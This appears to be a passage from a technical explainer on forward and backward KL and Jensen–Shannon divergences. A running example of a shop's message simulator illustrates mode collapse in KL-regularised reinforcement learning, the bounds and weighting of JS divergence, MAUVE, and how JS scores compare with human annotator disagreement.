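KL(Q‖G) = KL(Q‖Q₀) − (1/β)·Σ Q(y)R(y) + ln Z = ln Z − J(Q)/β.

Z does not depend on Q, so the model with the highest J has the lowest backward KL to G. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* treats G as the result of updating a prior belief, Q₀, on the evidence of the reward.

It would be easy to conclude that these models lose variety because backward KL is mode-seeking. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the cause usually lies in G, which can itself have only one mode. Under G, the ratio between two outputs is

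G(y₁)/G(y₂) = [Q₀(y₁)/Q₀(y₂)] × exp((R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β).

They take a common setting, β = 0.001, and two outputs that are equally likely at the start. If one has a reward 0.1 higher, it becomes e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³, times as likely as the other. A model that matched G perfectly would in practice never produce the lower-reward output.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because G gives a nonzero probability to everything that Q₀ can produce. That is true, but an output with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will practically never be sampled.

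Replacing the penalty with the forward KL, β·KL(Q₀‖Q), does not make the method mode-covering training. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the resulting gradient is not that of a forward KL to any fixed target. The best model assigns y the probability β·Q₀(y)/(Λ − R(y)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities sum to one.

To compare the two penalties, suppose the shop starts with a perfect simulator and a judge gives parcel questions a reward of 1.1 and everything else 1.0. The real share of damaged goods is 0.19, and this is what it becomes in the best model:

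| Penalty strength β | With backward KL penalty | With forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.000017 | 0.018 |
| 0.001 | 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.0019 |

The direction of the KL penalty makes little difference when the penalty is strong. When it is weak, the forward penalty preserves far more of the mode, but at β = 0.001 damaged goods still appear at a hundredth of the correct frequency. The slight preference for parcel questions and the value of β cause most of this shortfall.

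When all correct answers earn the same reward, as in most mathematics training, the exponential cancels and correct answers keep the proportions they had in Q₀, so reducing β does not help an unusual correct answer catch up with a common one. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by rewarding Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, for producing either 1 or 2. Across several penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed onto a single number, usually 1, which the starting model preferred. The theory explains why training did not even out the two numbers, but it does not fully explain the collapse, because G would keep the starting ratio. Runs that ended on 2 went against both G and the starting model's preference, so something in the optimisation must have contributed.

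*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers one explanation, for models that cannot represent G exactly. The backward KL to G weights each gain in the share of correct answers by 1/β, so at β = 0.001, going from 99% to 100% correct by itself lowers the KL by 10 nats. A model can then lose nearly all its variety to gain that last 1%, keeping as little as one in 22,000 of its correct answers by probability, and still end up closer to G. In this account, backward KL is mode-seeking because the model cannot match its target exactly.

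GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the target by replacing the reward for every answer y above a quality threshold with R(z) + β·[ln Q₀(z) − ln Q₀(y)], where z is a good answer that is likely under the starting model. Substituting this reward into the formula for G cancels Q₀(y) and makes all good answers equally probable. In the 1-or-2 task, many runs with this reward produced both numbers about equally often.

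They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model on open-ended questions. The starting model averaged 4.01 distinct kinds of answer. Their method averaged 4.14 with the backward penalty and 4.62 with the forward one, and two standard algorithms averaged 3.88 and 3.96. The standard errors are about 0.25, so only the forward result stands out. Every trained version scored lower than the starting model on a measure of how much the answers differed in meaning. In a drug-design test, the method found slightly more good molecules than the standard one (6,834 against 6,569 in one task), but results on broader measures of chemical variety were mixed.

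A simulator needs the right share of each type, and those shares may not be equal. If each of the shop's four types counted as one good answer, this method would aim for 25% invoice requests and create a large spurious mode. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each reward by the model's own probability of the outcome, so that outcomes appear in proportion to their rewards. This would also give equal shares to four equally rewarded types. The paper attributes collapse to maximizing average reward and says that a KL penalty only works against it.

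*The Choice of Divergence* (2026) gives the direction a larger role, calling it a neglected key to the loss of variety. Models that lose variety often solve more problems on the first try but fewer within several tries. The shop's table gives this view some support, since the forward penalty kept a thousand times more damaged-goods messages at β = 0.01. *SAGE* (2026) reviews attempts to weaken or replace the usual penalty. It reports that they can widen a model's range but often make training unstable, and that models may then exploit flaws in the reward or do worse on the first try.

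### What the objective tells us about missed modes

Maximum-likelihood training gives some assurance that a model covers common types of message. Sorting messages into types can never raise the KL divergence, so the forward KL between types is at most the forward KL between full messages. If the full-message KL is 0.1 nats, the model's share of damaged-goods messages can't be below about 6%. But the full-message KL is usually far higher, and even the 5 nats of the earlier 500-token example are compatible with a damaged-goods share of 3 in 10 trillion. The shop therefore can't tell from a low training loss whether a simulator covers a common type of request.

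Backward KL in distillation is a reason to suspect missed modes, especially when the student is much smaller than its teacher. In reinforcement learning, the formula for G is more informative than the direction of the penalty, because the rewards, β and the starting model's shares determine which modes the target nearly eliminates. Those shares have to be measured by counting outputs, and the 1-or-2 experiment shows that the trained model may lose even more than G does.

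Published descriptions of the objective can also be wrong. GX-Chen and colleagues cite evidence that GRPO, a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm, may use an estimate of the forward KL where its designers intended the backward KL. Zucchet and Linderman found a distillation paper that reports using backward KL, but its code uses forward KL. The shop should sort a sample of the simulator's messages into types and compare the share of each type with its share in real messages. It should do this after the last stage of training, because each stage can remove modes that the previous one kept.

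## What is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and why is it built on a mixture?

Forward and backward KL rank the shop's two models in opposite orders, and either can be infinite if one distribution gives zero probability to a single type of message that occurs in the other. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, which gives one finite number. Jianhua Lin's 1991 paper made the measure well known, but *On the Jensen–Shannon Divergence and the Variation Distance for Categorical Probability Distributions* (Corander, Remes and Koski, 2021) traces it to 1969, when Sibson introduced it as the "information radius".

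### Comparing both distributions with their average

Suppose the shop puts equal numbers of real messages and model A's messages into one pile. The shares in the pile are the mixture M, with M(x) = ½P(x) + ½Q(x). For model A they are 55% parcels, 34% returns, 10% damaged goods and 1% invoices. The JS divergence is the average of two KL divergences, each measured to this mixture:

JS(P, Q) = ½·KL(P‖M) + ½·KL(Q‖M)

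Swapping P and Q doesn't change the JS divergence. Since Q(x) is never negative, M(x) is at least half of P(x), so P(x)/M(x) is at most 2. The same holds for Q(x)/M(x). Every log-ratio in the sum is therefore at most ln 2, and so is their average. The JS divergence thus lies between 0 and ln 2, which is about 0.693 nats, or exactly 1 bit.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence reaches its maximum of ln 2 when P and Q have no outcome in common. The mixture M(x) is then half of P(x) wherever real data occur and half of Q(x) wherever the model's outputs occur, so every log-ratio equals ln 2. Both KL divergences between P and Q are infinite in this case.

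Adding the forward and backward KL would also give a symmetric measure, known as the Jeffreys divergence, but it is infinite whenever either KL is. The note *Inequalities between the Jenson-Shannon and Jeffreys divergences* explains that when one probability shrinks towards zero and the other stays fixed, the Jeffreys divergence grows without limit, while the JS divergence settles at some value below ln 2. For damaged goods, each tenfold cut in the model's share adds 0.44 nats to the forward KL, but the contribution to the JS divergence can never exceed ½ × 0.19 × ln 2 = 0.066 nats.

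Here is what each type of request contributes to the JS divergence of the two models, in nats:

| Type of request | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Parcel | 0.0023 | 0.0028 |
| Return | 0.0024 | 0.0011 |
| Damaged goods | 0.0495 | 0.0012 |
| Tax invoice | 0 | 0.0527 |
| Total | 0.0541 | 0.0578 |

These rows need no correction, because the amounts it would add to the two halves cancel. No row is negative, and the faulty type has the largest one.

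But the totals are almost the same, even though the two models have opposite faults. For purer versions of these faults, the totals are equal. One model writes only parcel and return questions, in the right proportion, and leaves out 20% of the real data. Another reproduces the real data in 80% of its messages and writes junk in the rest. Both have a JS divergence of 0.075, because the second comparison is the first with P and Q exchanged.

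### What one message tells us about its source

JS divergence also has a meaning of its own, which doesn't depend on KL. Toss a fair coin to decide whether to draw a message from the real customers or from the model, and show someone the message but not the coin. Before reading it, that person has one bit of uncertainty about the source. Afterwards, the probability that the message is real is

t(x) = P(x) / (P(x) + Q(x)).

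With model A, a damaged-goods message is real with probability 0.19/0.20 = 95%, which leaves only 0.29 bits of uncertainty. An invoice request is equally common in both sources and leaves the full bit. The JS divergence is the average reduction in uncertainty:

JS(P, Q) = Σ M(x)·[ln 2 − h(t(x))]

where h(t) = −t ln t − (1 − t) ln(1 − t) is the uncertainty that remains. The documentation of dit, a Python library for information theory, makes the same point with two urns of coloured balls: the JS divergence is the information that a ball's colour gives about which urn it came from. One message from the shop's pile carries 0.078 bits about its source for model A and 0.083 bits for model B. Damaged goods supply 0.071 of model A's 0.078 bits, although they make up only a tenth of the pile.

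The same quantity can be written with entropies. KL(P‖M) is the cross-entropy of P and M minus the entropy of P, and likewise for Q. Averaging the two cross-entropies gives −Σ M(x) ln M(x), the entropy of M, so

JS(P, Q) = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q).

For model A this is 0.972 − ½(1.069 + 0.766) = 0.054. The mixture is more varied than its two sources are on average, entirely because the sources differ.

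Why compare with M and not with some other distribution in between? For any distribution R,

½·KL(P‖R) + ½·KL(Q‖R) = JS(P, Q) + KL(M‖R).

Osterreicher and Vajda (2003) give a version of this identity in *A New Class of Metric Divergences on Probability Spaces* and note that Csiszár used it in 1975. The last term is never negative and is zero only when R is M, so M is the distribution closest to P and Q on average. If the shop had to store real and simulated messages with one shared code, the best code would be designed for M, and the JS divergence would be the average extra code length per message compared with using a separate code for each source.

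### The best possible classifier

A program that tries to tell real messages from generated ones faces the same task as the person with the hidden coin. If it has to name a source, its best choice is whichever one produces the message more often. Its accuracy is then ½(1 + TV), where TV is the total variation distance:

TV(P, Q) = ½·Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

This is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0.18 for model A and 0.19 for model B, so the best classifier is right 59% of the time on model A's pile and 59.5% on model B's. Some papers, including one by Corander and colleagues, leave out the ½, which doubles the number.

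JS divergence corresponds to a classifier that outputs probabilities rather than yes-or-no labels. The classifier assigns message x a probability D(x) of being real, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true source. The lowest possible average loss is ln 2 − JS(P, Q), and only D(x) = t(x) achieves it. A trained classifier does at least slightly worse in practice, so ln 2 minus its loss is a lower bound on the JS divergence, apart from sampling error. A weak classifier therefore makes the model look closer to the real data than it is.

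The original adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, put this to use in training. The discriminator adjusts D to maximise

(average of ln D(x) over real data) + (average of ln(1 − D(x)) over model outputs),

and the generator tries to make the same quantity small. With the best discriminator, D(x) = P(x)/(2M(x)), the two averages become KL(P‖M) − ln 2 and KL(Q‖M) − ln 2, which add up to 2·JS(P, Q) − 2 ln 2. The generator is then minimising the JS divergence. *Triple-to-Text* (2019), a paper on turning database entries into sentences, states the condition plainly: this equivalence needs a perfect discriminator. It also describes an alternative called CoT, which trains a third model on the mixture by maximum likelihood and uses it in place of M. The paper reports that training this third model could be problematic in practice.

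### How JS relates to KL and to total variation

The average of two positive numbers is never smaller than the square root of their product, so ln M(x) ≥ ½ ln P(x) + ½ ln Q(x). Subtracting both sides from ln P(x) gives

ln(P(x)/M(x)) ≤ ½ ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

Averaging over the real data shows that KL(P‖M) is at most half of the forward KL. In the same way, KL(Q‖M) is at most half of the backward KL. Hence

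JS(P, Q) ≤ ¼·[KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P)].

Taneja, Pardo and Menendez credit this inequality to Burbea and Rao, and to Sgarro. It gives upper limits of 0.142 for model A and 0.153 for model B, well above their actual scores. The inequality also holds with 1/8 in place of 1/4, which lowers the limits to 0.071 and 0.076. The smaller factor works because, with both formulas written as functions of the ratio u = P/Q, the second derivative of the JS formula divided by that of the Jeffreys formula is u/(2(1 + u)²), which is never more than 1/8.

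When P and Q nearly agree, u is close to 1 everywhere and the JS divergence is almost exactly an eighth of the sum of the two KLs. The two KLs are also nearly equal, so JS is about a quarter of either one. A JS divergence of 0.01 therefore corresponds to a KL of roughly 0.04, and the smaller number does not mean a better fit. Corander and colleagues study simulators, for example of bacterial evolution, that can generate data but have no usable formula for its probability. They prove that if the simulator can produce the true distribution, choosing the settings with the lowest JS divergence gives, with enough data, the same answer as maximum likelihood.

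Lin's 1991 paper also bounds the JS divergence by the total variation distance:

JS(P, Q) ≤ ln 2 · TV(P, Q), or simply JS ≤ TV in bits.

The proof uses the classifier. The curve h(t) lies on or above the two line segments that rise from zero at t = 0 and t = 1 to ln 2 at t = ½, so a message x removes at most ln 2 × |2t(x) − 1| of uncertainty. Multiplying this bound by M(x) gives ln 2 × ½|P(x) − Q(x)|, and summing over all messages gives ln 2 × TV.

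Osterreicher and Vajda add a lower bound, and the two bounds together show how much JS can vary at a fixed TV. With model A's TV of 0.18, JS must lie between 0.016 and 0.125. The lower end occurs if, for example, a shop has only two types of request, with real shares of 59% and 41%, and the model swaps them. The upper end occurs if the model drops an 18% type, writes junk in its place and gets everything else right. The best classifier is 59% accurate in both cases. In the first case, its confidence about a source never exceeds 59%, while in the second it can identify the source of 18% of the pile with certainty but has to guess on the rest. At the same TV, JS is higher for the model whose differences are concentrated in outputs that clearly reveal their source.

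### Divergence or distance, nats or bits?

A metric is a distance that is symmetric, is zero only between identical points, and never makes a detour through a third point shorter than the direct route. JS divergence fails the last condition. For example, it is 0.216 nats between a coin that always lands heads and a fair coin, and 0.216 between the fair coin and one that always lands tails. These add up to 0.432, but the divergence between the always-heads and always-tails coins is 0.693. The square root of JS divergence meets the condition, and in this example 0.465 + 0.465 is more than 0.833.

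The square root of the JS divergence, usually called the JS distance, is a metric. Endres and Schindelin, in *A new metric for probability distributions*, and Osterreicher and Vajda both published this result in 2003. Osterreicher and Vajda prove it for a family of divergences that includes KL(P‖M) + KL(Q‖M), which is twice the JS divergence. The factor of two doesn't affect whether the square root is a metric.

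With a metric, the shop can compare the two models with each other as well as with the data. Model A is 0.233 from the real customers and model B is 0.240, but they are 0.326 from each other. Two models with nearly the same fault could not be further from each other than from the data, so A and B have different faults despite their similar scores.

Unfortunately, the same comparison now has four possible values:

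| What is reported | Model A | Model B | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| JS divergence, nats | 0.054 | 0.058 | 0.693 |
| JS divergence, bits | 0.078 | 0.083 | 1 |
| JS distance, from nats | 0.233 | 0.240 | 0.833 |
| JS distance, from bits | 0.279 | 0.289 | 1 |

The Python library SciPy returns the distance and uses natural logarithms unless the user sets another base. A GitHub user reported that a different package's Jensen–Shannon "distance" was actually the divergence. Papers also differ in what they mean by JSD. Corander and colleagues use it for the divergence, while Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, uses it for the distance, with a footnote explaining that the divergence is more usual.

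Choosing between the JS distance and the JS divergence can make a model look much better or worse. Elle measures how well reward models, which score a language model's answers, match people's opinions. The alignment score is one minus the JS distance divided by its largest possible value, averaged over questions. Model A would get 0.72 on this scale, but 0.92 if the score used the divergence instead. Squaring a single distance recovers the divergence, but squaring an average of distances generally gives less than the average divergence.

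### Changing the weights

The half-and-half mixture is only one choice. Let π be the share of real data in the pile, so that M_π = πP + (1 − π)Q. The weighted, or generalised, JS divergence is

JS_π = π·KL(P‖M_π) + (1 − π)·KL(Q‖M_π).

JS_π is still the information that a message carries about its source, but the coin now picks the real data with probability π. Corander and colleagues show that the maximum of JS_π is the entropy of that coin, h(π). When π is 0 or 1, the source is known in advance, so JS_π is zero.

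JS_π falls to zero as π goes to 0 or 1, but Huszár shows that rescaling it recovers the two KL divergences in these limits. As π goes to 0, JS_π/π approaches the forward KL, KL(P‖Q). The first term of JS_π/π is KL(P‖M_π), which approaches KL(P‖Q) because M_π approaches Q. The second term vanishes because M_π differs from Q only by π(P − Q). For small differences, KL divergence is proportional to the square of the difference, so this term is of order π² before the division by π and of order π after it. By symmetry, JS_π/(1 − π) approaches the backward KL, KL(Q‖P), as π goes to 1.

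Dividing by π(1 − π) puts both limits on one scale. These are the values for the shop, in nats:

| Share of real data π | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (forward KL) | 0.397 | 0.181 |
| 0.1 | 0.319 | 0.188 |
| 0.5 (four times JS) | 0.216 | 0.231 |
| 0.9 | 0.177 | 0.342 |
| Near 1 (backward KL) | 0.170 | 0.429 |

Model B is better at the top of the table and model A is better at the bottom. The order changes between weights of 0.1 and 0.5, and the two models are still close at 0.5, so the near-tie in JS is partly a result of using equal weights.

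Huszár proposed the weighted version as a training objective. In an adversarial network, π is the proportion of real examples in the discriminator's training data, so changing it is a small modification, although Huszár did not test whether this makes training less stable. He fitted a single isotropic Gaussian to two-dimensional data. With π = 0.1 the Gaussian spread out as in maximum likelihood, and with π = 0.99 it concentrated as it does under backward KL. The ordinary JS divergence, at π = 0.5, behaved more like backward KL than forward KL.

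*When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (Haffoudhi, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) uses the same idea for distillation. Its objective is a generalised JS divergence between teacher and student, with a parameter that moves it from forward to backward KL. The main comparison uses only forward and backward KL.

### The whole curve, and MAUVE

Instead of averaging KL(P‖M_π) and KL(Q‖M_π), one can keep them as a pair and plot the pair as π runs from 0 to 1. *Precision-Recall Curves Using Information Divergence Frontiers* (Djolonga, Lucic and colleagues, 2019) considers the pair KL(P‖R) and KL(Q‖R) for any distribution R, and defines a divergence frontier as the pairs in which neither value can be lowered without raising the other. For KL divergence, the choices of R that give these pairs are exactly the mixtures M_π. This follows from the weighted form of the earlier identity, π·KL(P‖R)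 + (1 − π)·KL(Q‖R) = JS_π + KL(M_π‖R), whose right side is smallest when R = M_π.

At π = 0 the frontier gives the forward KL and a zero, and at π = 1 a zero and the backward KL. The JS divergence is the average of the pair at π = 0.5. Here are three points on each model's curve, in nats:

| π | A: KL(P‖M_π) | A: KL(Q‖M_π) | B: KL(P‖M_π) | B: KL(Q‖M_π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.217 | 0.008 | 0.159 | 0.001 |
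| 0.5 | 0.037 | 0.071 | 0.076 | 0.039 |
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.149 | 0.009 | 0.231 |

Researchers disagree about which of KL(P‖R) and KL(Q‖R) measures missed modes and which measures spurious ones. Djolonga and colleagues treat R as covering everything that either source produces. KL(P‖R) is large when R contains a lot that real data lack, so they read it as lost precision and KL(Q‖R) as lost recall. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, read them the other way round. They call KL(P‖M_π) a soft measure of human text that the model cannot produce, and KL(Q‖M_π) a soft measure of model text that people would not write.

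The table shows that each reading is right for some values of π. At π = 0.1, KL(P‖M_π) is higher for model A, which nearly omits damaged goods, as Pillutla and colleagues would expect. The mixture is then almost all model output, so the divergence is close to the forward KL. At π = 0.5 it is higher for model B, which has the spurious mode, as Djolonga and colleagues would expect. An even mixture always contains at least half of every real mode, so omitting one adds little to the divergence, while a large spurious mode lowers the probability of all the real ones. KL(Q‖M_π) is the mirror image and follows the reading of Pillutla and colleagues only when π is close to 1. The fault that one point on the curve indicates therefore depends on π.

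MAUVE turns the whole curve into one score for generated text. Pillutla and colleagues needed a measure that stays finite, because many methods of choosing the next word, such as nucleus sampling, rule out unlikely words altogether and so give some human text a probability of zero. After grouping the texts into clusters, they convert each pair of KL divergences into a point between 0 and 1 on both axes,

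(exp(−c·KL(Q‖M_π)), exp(−c·KL(P‖M_π))),

where c is a positive constant. The MAUVE score is the area under the curve that these points trace. It is 1 when the model matches human text exactly and falls towards 0 as they diverge, so unlike with the divergences, higher is better.

With c = 1, models A and B both score about 0.99. A larger c lowers both scores and makes small gaps easier to see, so MAUVE scores are comparable only if they use the same constant. Swapping P and Q reflects the curve in the diagonal and leaves the area unchanged, so the model that omits 20% of the real data and the one that writes 20% junk also tie on MAUVE for every c. A plot of the two mirror-image curves would show the difference. *Divergence Frontiers for Generative Models* (Liu, Pillutla and colleagues, 2021) offers another way to summarise such curves, called frontier integrals.

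## When is Jensen–Shannon the better choice, and what does it hide?

The JS divergence is finite for any two distributions and has the same value in either order, which makes it useful for some comparisons that KL divergence handles badly. But because it has an upper bound, a missing rare mode barely changes it, and because it is symmetric, it doesn't show whether the model missed modes or produced spurious ones.

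### Comparisons that suit JS

Zero counts are a good reason to choose JS, because they can make either direction of KL infinite. They often occur in surveys and labelling tasks, where a handful of people may not cover every category.

*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies an extreme case. Three to five people labelled each of 2,000 Reddit comments using 28 categories of emotion, and four language models each labelled every comment 40 times. For any one comment, most of the categories have a share of zero. The average JS divergence between the people's labels and a model's ranged from 0.45 to 0.59 bits, while the average KL divergence ranged from 14.2 to 19.9. Even if the KL scores are in bits, a log-ratio of 14 means that one share is about 16,000 times the other, and shares based on five people and 40 responses can't differ by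 that much unless one of them is zero. The KL scores therefore depend mostly on the tiny number used in place of zero. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, had the lowest KL of the four and nearly the highest JS.

JS also suits comparisons in which neither distribution is the truth. Inoshita and colleagues chose it partly for this reason, since they treat people and models as two groups of judges and don't assume either is right. The same holds if the shop compares this year's customers with last year's, or one half of a group of annotators with the other. In these comparisons, "missed" and "spurious" have no meaning, and swapping the two distributions would change a KL divergence.

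Averages over many questions are easier to interpret with JS, because one question can change them only slightly. Suppose a model matches the public perfectly on 99 survey questions, but on the hundredth it always answers yes, while the public is evenly split. The average forward KL is infinite. The average JS is 0.002 nats, and it couldn't exceed 0.007 however badly the model did on that question. The average JS can therefore hide a serious failure on one question, so the spread of the scores matters as much as their average. In the emotion study, the standard deviation across comments was about 0.3 bits, more than half of most models' averages.

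Finally, JS helps when there are many models to rank or to draw on a map. Ten candidate simulators form 45 pairs. KL divergence gives two numbers for each pair, and neither model is the reference that would determine which number to use. The JS distance gives one number and is a true metric, so if two simulators are 0.05 apart, their distances from the real customers can't differ by more than 0.05. The shop can therefore group similar simulators and test one from each group first.

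### A missing rare mode barely changes the score

Suppose a type of request has a share e in the real data, and a model never produces it but gets the proportions of everything else right. Within the missing type, the mixture M is half of P, so the log-ratio is ln 2 and the type adds ½ × e × ln 2 to the JS divergence. Everywhere else, the model's shares are slightly too high, by a factor of 1/(1 − e), and this adds only about e²/8. In total,

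JS ≈ 0.347e + e²/8.

If a model never produces a type that makes up 1% of the data, such as the shop's invoice requests, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.0035 nats, or half a percent of its maximum, while the forward KL is infinite. Because Jensen–Shannon is symmetric, a model that writes 1% junk also scores 0.0035.

An ordinary mismatch can produce the same JS divergence of 0.0035, for example when a model writes 7.4 percentage points too few parcel questions and 7.4 too many return questions but is otherwise perfect. The shop would hardly notice this mismatch when testing its assistant, but it could never test invoice requests with a simulator that doesn't write any.

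JS also hardly distinguishes a type that is very rare in the model's output from one that is absent. Here the real share of invoice requests stays at 1%, and the model keeps the other types in proportion:

| Model's share of invoice requests | JS, nats | Forward KL, nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.0004 | 0.002 |
| 0.01% | 0.0032 | 0.036 |
| 0.0001% | 0.0035 | 0.082 |
| 0 | 0.0035 | infinite |

The forward KL keeps rising slowly, while the JS divergence has almost stopped rising by the second row. Missing types do add up. A model that left out about 15% of the real data, which could be fifteen different 1% types, would reach model A's score of 0.054. But if one particular rare request matters, JS is a poor way to detect its absence. Of the three measures, only backward KL is worse, because it scores the same gap at 0.010 on a scale with no maximum.

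The JS distance, which is the square root of the divergence, is more sensitive to small gaps than the divergence. When a 1% type is missing, the distance is 7% of its maximum. Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) use the distance to compare models with survey respondents in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, and they warn that it is sensitive to sparsely used answers and may overstate the differences between distributions. Their concern is fair because taking the square root enlarges small gaps, but the divergence itself shrinks them and can hide a missing type.

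### Fitting a model by minimising JS

Although JS is symmetric, it often isn't neutral between missed and spurious modes when used as a training objective. When Theis and colleagues and Huszár fitted bell curves by minimizing JS, the results were closer to the backward KL fit than to the forward KL fit. Theis and colleagues reached the same solution from random starting points as from the maximum-likelihood fit, so the choice of starting point doesn't explain their result. Huszár made his illustration with their software, so the two results are not fully independent.

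Li and Farnia (2023), in *Mode-Seeking Divergences*, list conflicting descriptions of JS from earlier papers, which called it comparatively mode-seeking, comparatively mode-covering, neither, or either one depending on the situation. Most of these claims rested on experiments or informal arguments, so Li and Farnia set out to prove which divergences lead a one-peaked model to a real mode.

They consider divergences that average some function f of the ratio t = P(x)/Q(x) over the model's outputs. Both directions of KL and JS have this form. Two conditions on f matter most. The first limits the penalty for missing a mode. As the model's share of a mode goes to zero, t grows without bound, and the penalty per unit of missing probability approaches the limit of f(t)/t. For forward KL, f(t)/t is ln t, which also grows without bound. For JS the limit is ½ ln 2, the 0.347 in the rare-mode formula.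 The second condition is that f must be strongly curved for values of t from zero to somewhat above one. This range includes everything the model overproduces, so the condition ensures that the penalty for junk is large enough to keep the model away from the empty space between modes.

JS and backward KL satisfy both conditions, but forward KL fails the first. Li and Farnia prove that if the data consist of several symmetric peaks and the model has a single symmetric peak, the best fit under JS or backward KL is centred close to the centre of one of the data's peaks. Their bound on the distance between the two centres, relative to the width of the peaks, shrinks at the same rate for both divergences as the data's peaks move further apart. Total variation distance satisfies only a weaker version of the curvature condition, and its bound does not shrink.

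The words "further apart" are important. Take the earlier example with two equal peaks of variance 1, and compare a curve stretched over both with a curve on one peak:

| Position of the real peaks | JS of the stretched curve, nats | JS of the one-peak curve, nats |
|---|---|---|
| −3 and 3 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| −10 and 10 | 0.40 | 0.22 |

With the peaks at −3 and 3, backward KL is lower for the one-peak curve (0.69 against 0.94), but JS is lower for the stretched one. With the peaks at −10 and 10, JS is much lower for the one-peak curve. The penalty for missing half of the data is about the same at any separation, but a curve stretched over a wider gap puts more of its probability where there is little data. The curve with the lower JS therefore depends on how far apart the modes are, which may be why experiments on JS gave such different results.

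Li and Farnia also trained adversarial networks on data with eight or 25 peaks. A generator with no hidden layers can only produce one bell curve, and when trained on JS, it covered one of the peaks. Generators with more layers captured more of them. Networks trained on backward KL also concentrated on individual peaks, while those trained on forward KL did not. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the plain JS network produced the sharpest images of four networks, scoring 0.75 against 0.49 to 0.73 for the others, but also the least varied, scoring 9.23 against 9.61 to 9.72. None of the other three used forward KL, so these results don't show how JS and forward KL compare on real images. Adversarial training only approximates the divergence it targets, and in earlier experiments networks trained on forward KL also dropped modes, so the results on artificial peaks may not carry over.

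The theorem describes the best possible fit of a model with one peak, which training may not reach. A simulator that can set the share of each type freely would still recover the real shares by minimising JS. But if the shop tunes a simple simulator by its JS score, or keeps the lowest-scoring of several hundred variants, it should expect some of the simulators it selects to have dropped a rare type to match the common ones more closely.

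### Reading a score against human disagreement

A JS score between a model and a group of people is hard to interpret without knowing how much the people disagree with each other. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues, 2026) reports both the score and the disagreement. Trained annotators labeled passages from the debates by whether the speaker expressed solidarity with migrants, opposition to it, both or neither. Splitting solidarity and anti-solidarity by their grounds, such as compassion or economic exchange, gives ten labels instead of four.

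For each passage with at least three human labels, they turned the votes into a distribution and did the same with the votes of three open language models. They then computed two baselines. For human against human, they split the annotators at random ten times and averaged the results. For a random model, they shuffled the models' predictions across passages. These are the average JS divergences:

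| Compared with human labels | Ten labels | Four labels |
|---|---|---|
| Other humans | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Three models voting | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 alone | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Shuffled predictions | 0.69 | 0.47 |

The paper doesn't state the unit of its JS divergences, but they must be in bits, with a maximum of 1. The shuffled predictions score 0.69, which is close to ln 2, the maximum in nats. But their total variation distance is 0.75, and the JS divergence in nats is at most ln 2 times the total variation distance, so it could not exceed 0.52 here. Even shuffled predictions therefore score well below the maximum.

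On ten labels, the three models have a JS score of 0.39, close to the 0.35 of another group of humans. The excess of 0.04 is 12% of the gap between the human and shuffled scores. On four labels, the models' score falls to 0.22, but the human score falls further, so the excess grows to 0.10, or 29% of the gap. The models therefore do worse relative to people on four labels, even though their JS score is lower.

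The comparison with the baseline probably favors the models slightly. At most five people labelled each passage, so each half of a split contains only one to three votes, and groups that small differ by chance more than larger ones do. The models' votes are compared with those of the full set of annotators.

The scores of single models have a similar problem. A single model gives one label, which puts all its probability on that label. If two of three annotators choose one label and the third chooses another, a model that picks the majority label still has a JS divergence of 0.19 bits. Three models voting can split two to one and match the humans exactly. This probably explains much of their advantage, because on ten labels their majority label had the same macro-F1, an accuracy score that gives every label equal weight, as the best single open model's label.

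Even a score close to the human baseline can hide a serious bias. Kostikova and colleagues found that the models chose "none" too often, missing mild or indirect statements of solidarity, whereas people's disagreements were spread over neighbouring labels. A JS score averaged over passages doesn't distinguish scattered disagreement from a consistent lean in one direction, but the two have very different effects when someone adds up the labels to see how debate changed over time. The three models' estimate of the share of "none" in each decade had a root-mean-square error of 12.4 percentage points, which fell to 4.4 after a statistical correction that used human labels for a fifth of the passages.

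Inoshita and colleagues didn't report a human-versus-human score, which makes their numbers harder to interpret. But they sorted the comments by how far the annotators agreed, so we can work out that baseline at the two extremes. Any two separate groups of annotators have a JS divergence of zero on comments where everyone chose the same emotion, and of 1 bit, the maximum, on comments where no two annotators shared a label. The models scored 0.31 to 0.56 on the first kind of comment and 0.57 to 0.65 on the second.

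Compared with the human baseline, the models do worst on the comments where annotators agreed, even though their Jensen–Shannon divergence is higher where annotators disagreed. When three annotators chose three different emotions, a model that gave one of those three every time would still score 0.46, so 0.57 is not a large error. But a score of 0.31 on comments where everyone agreed is entirely model error. RoBERTa, a much smaller model that its makers had trained on human labels from the same collection, scored 0.10 on those comments and 0.30 overall.

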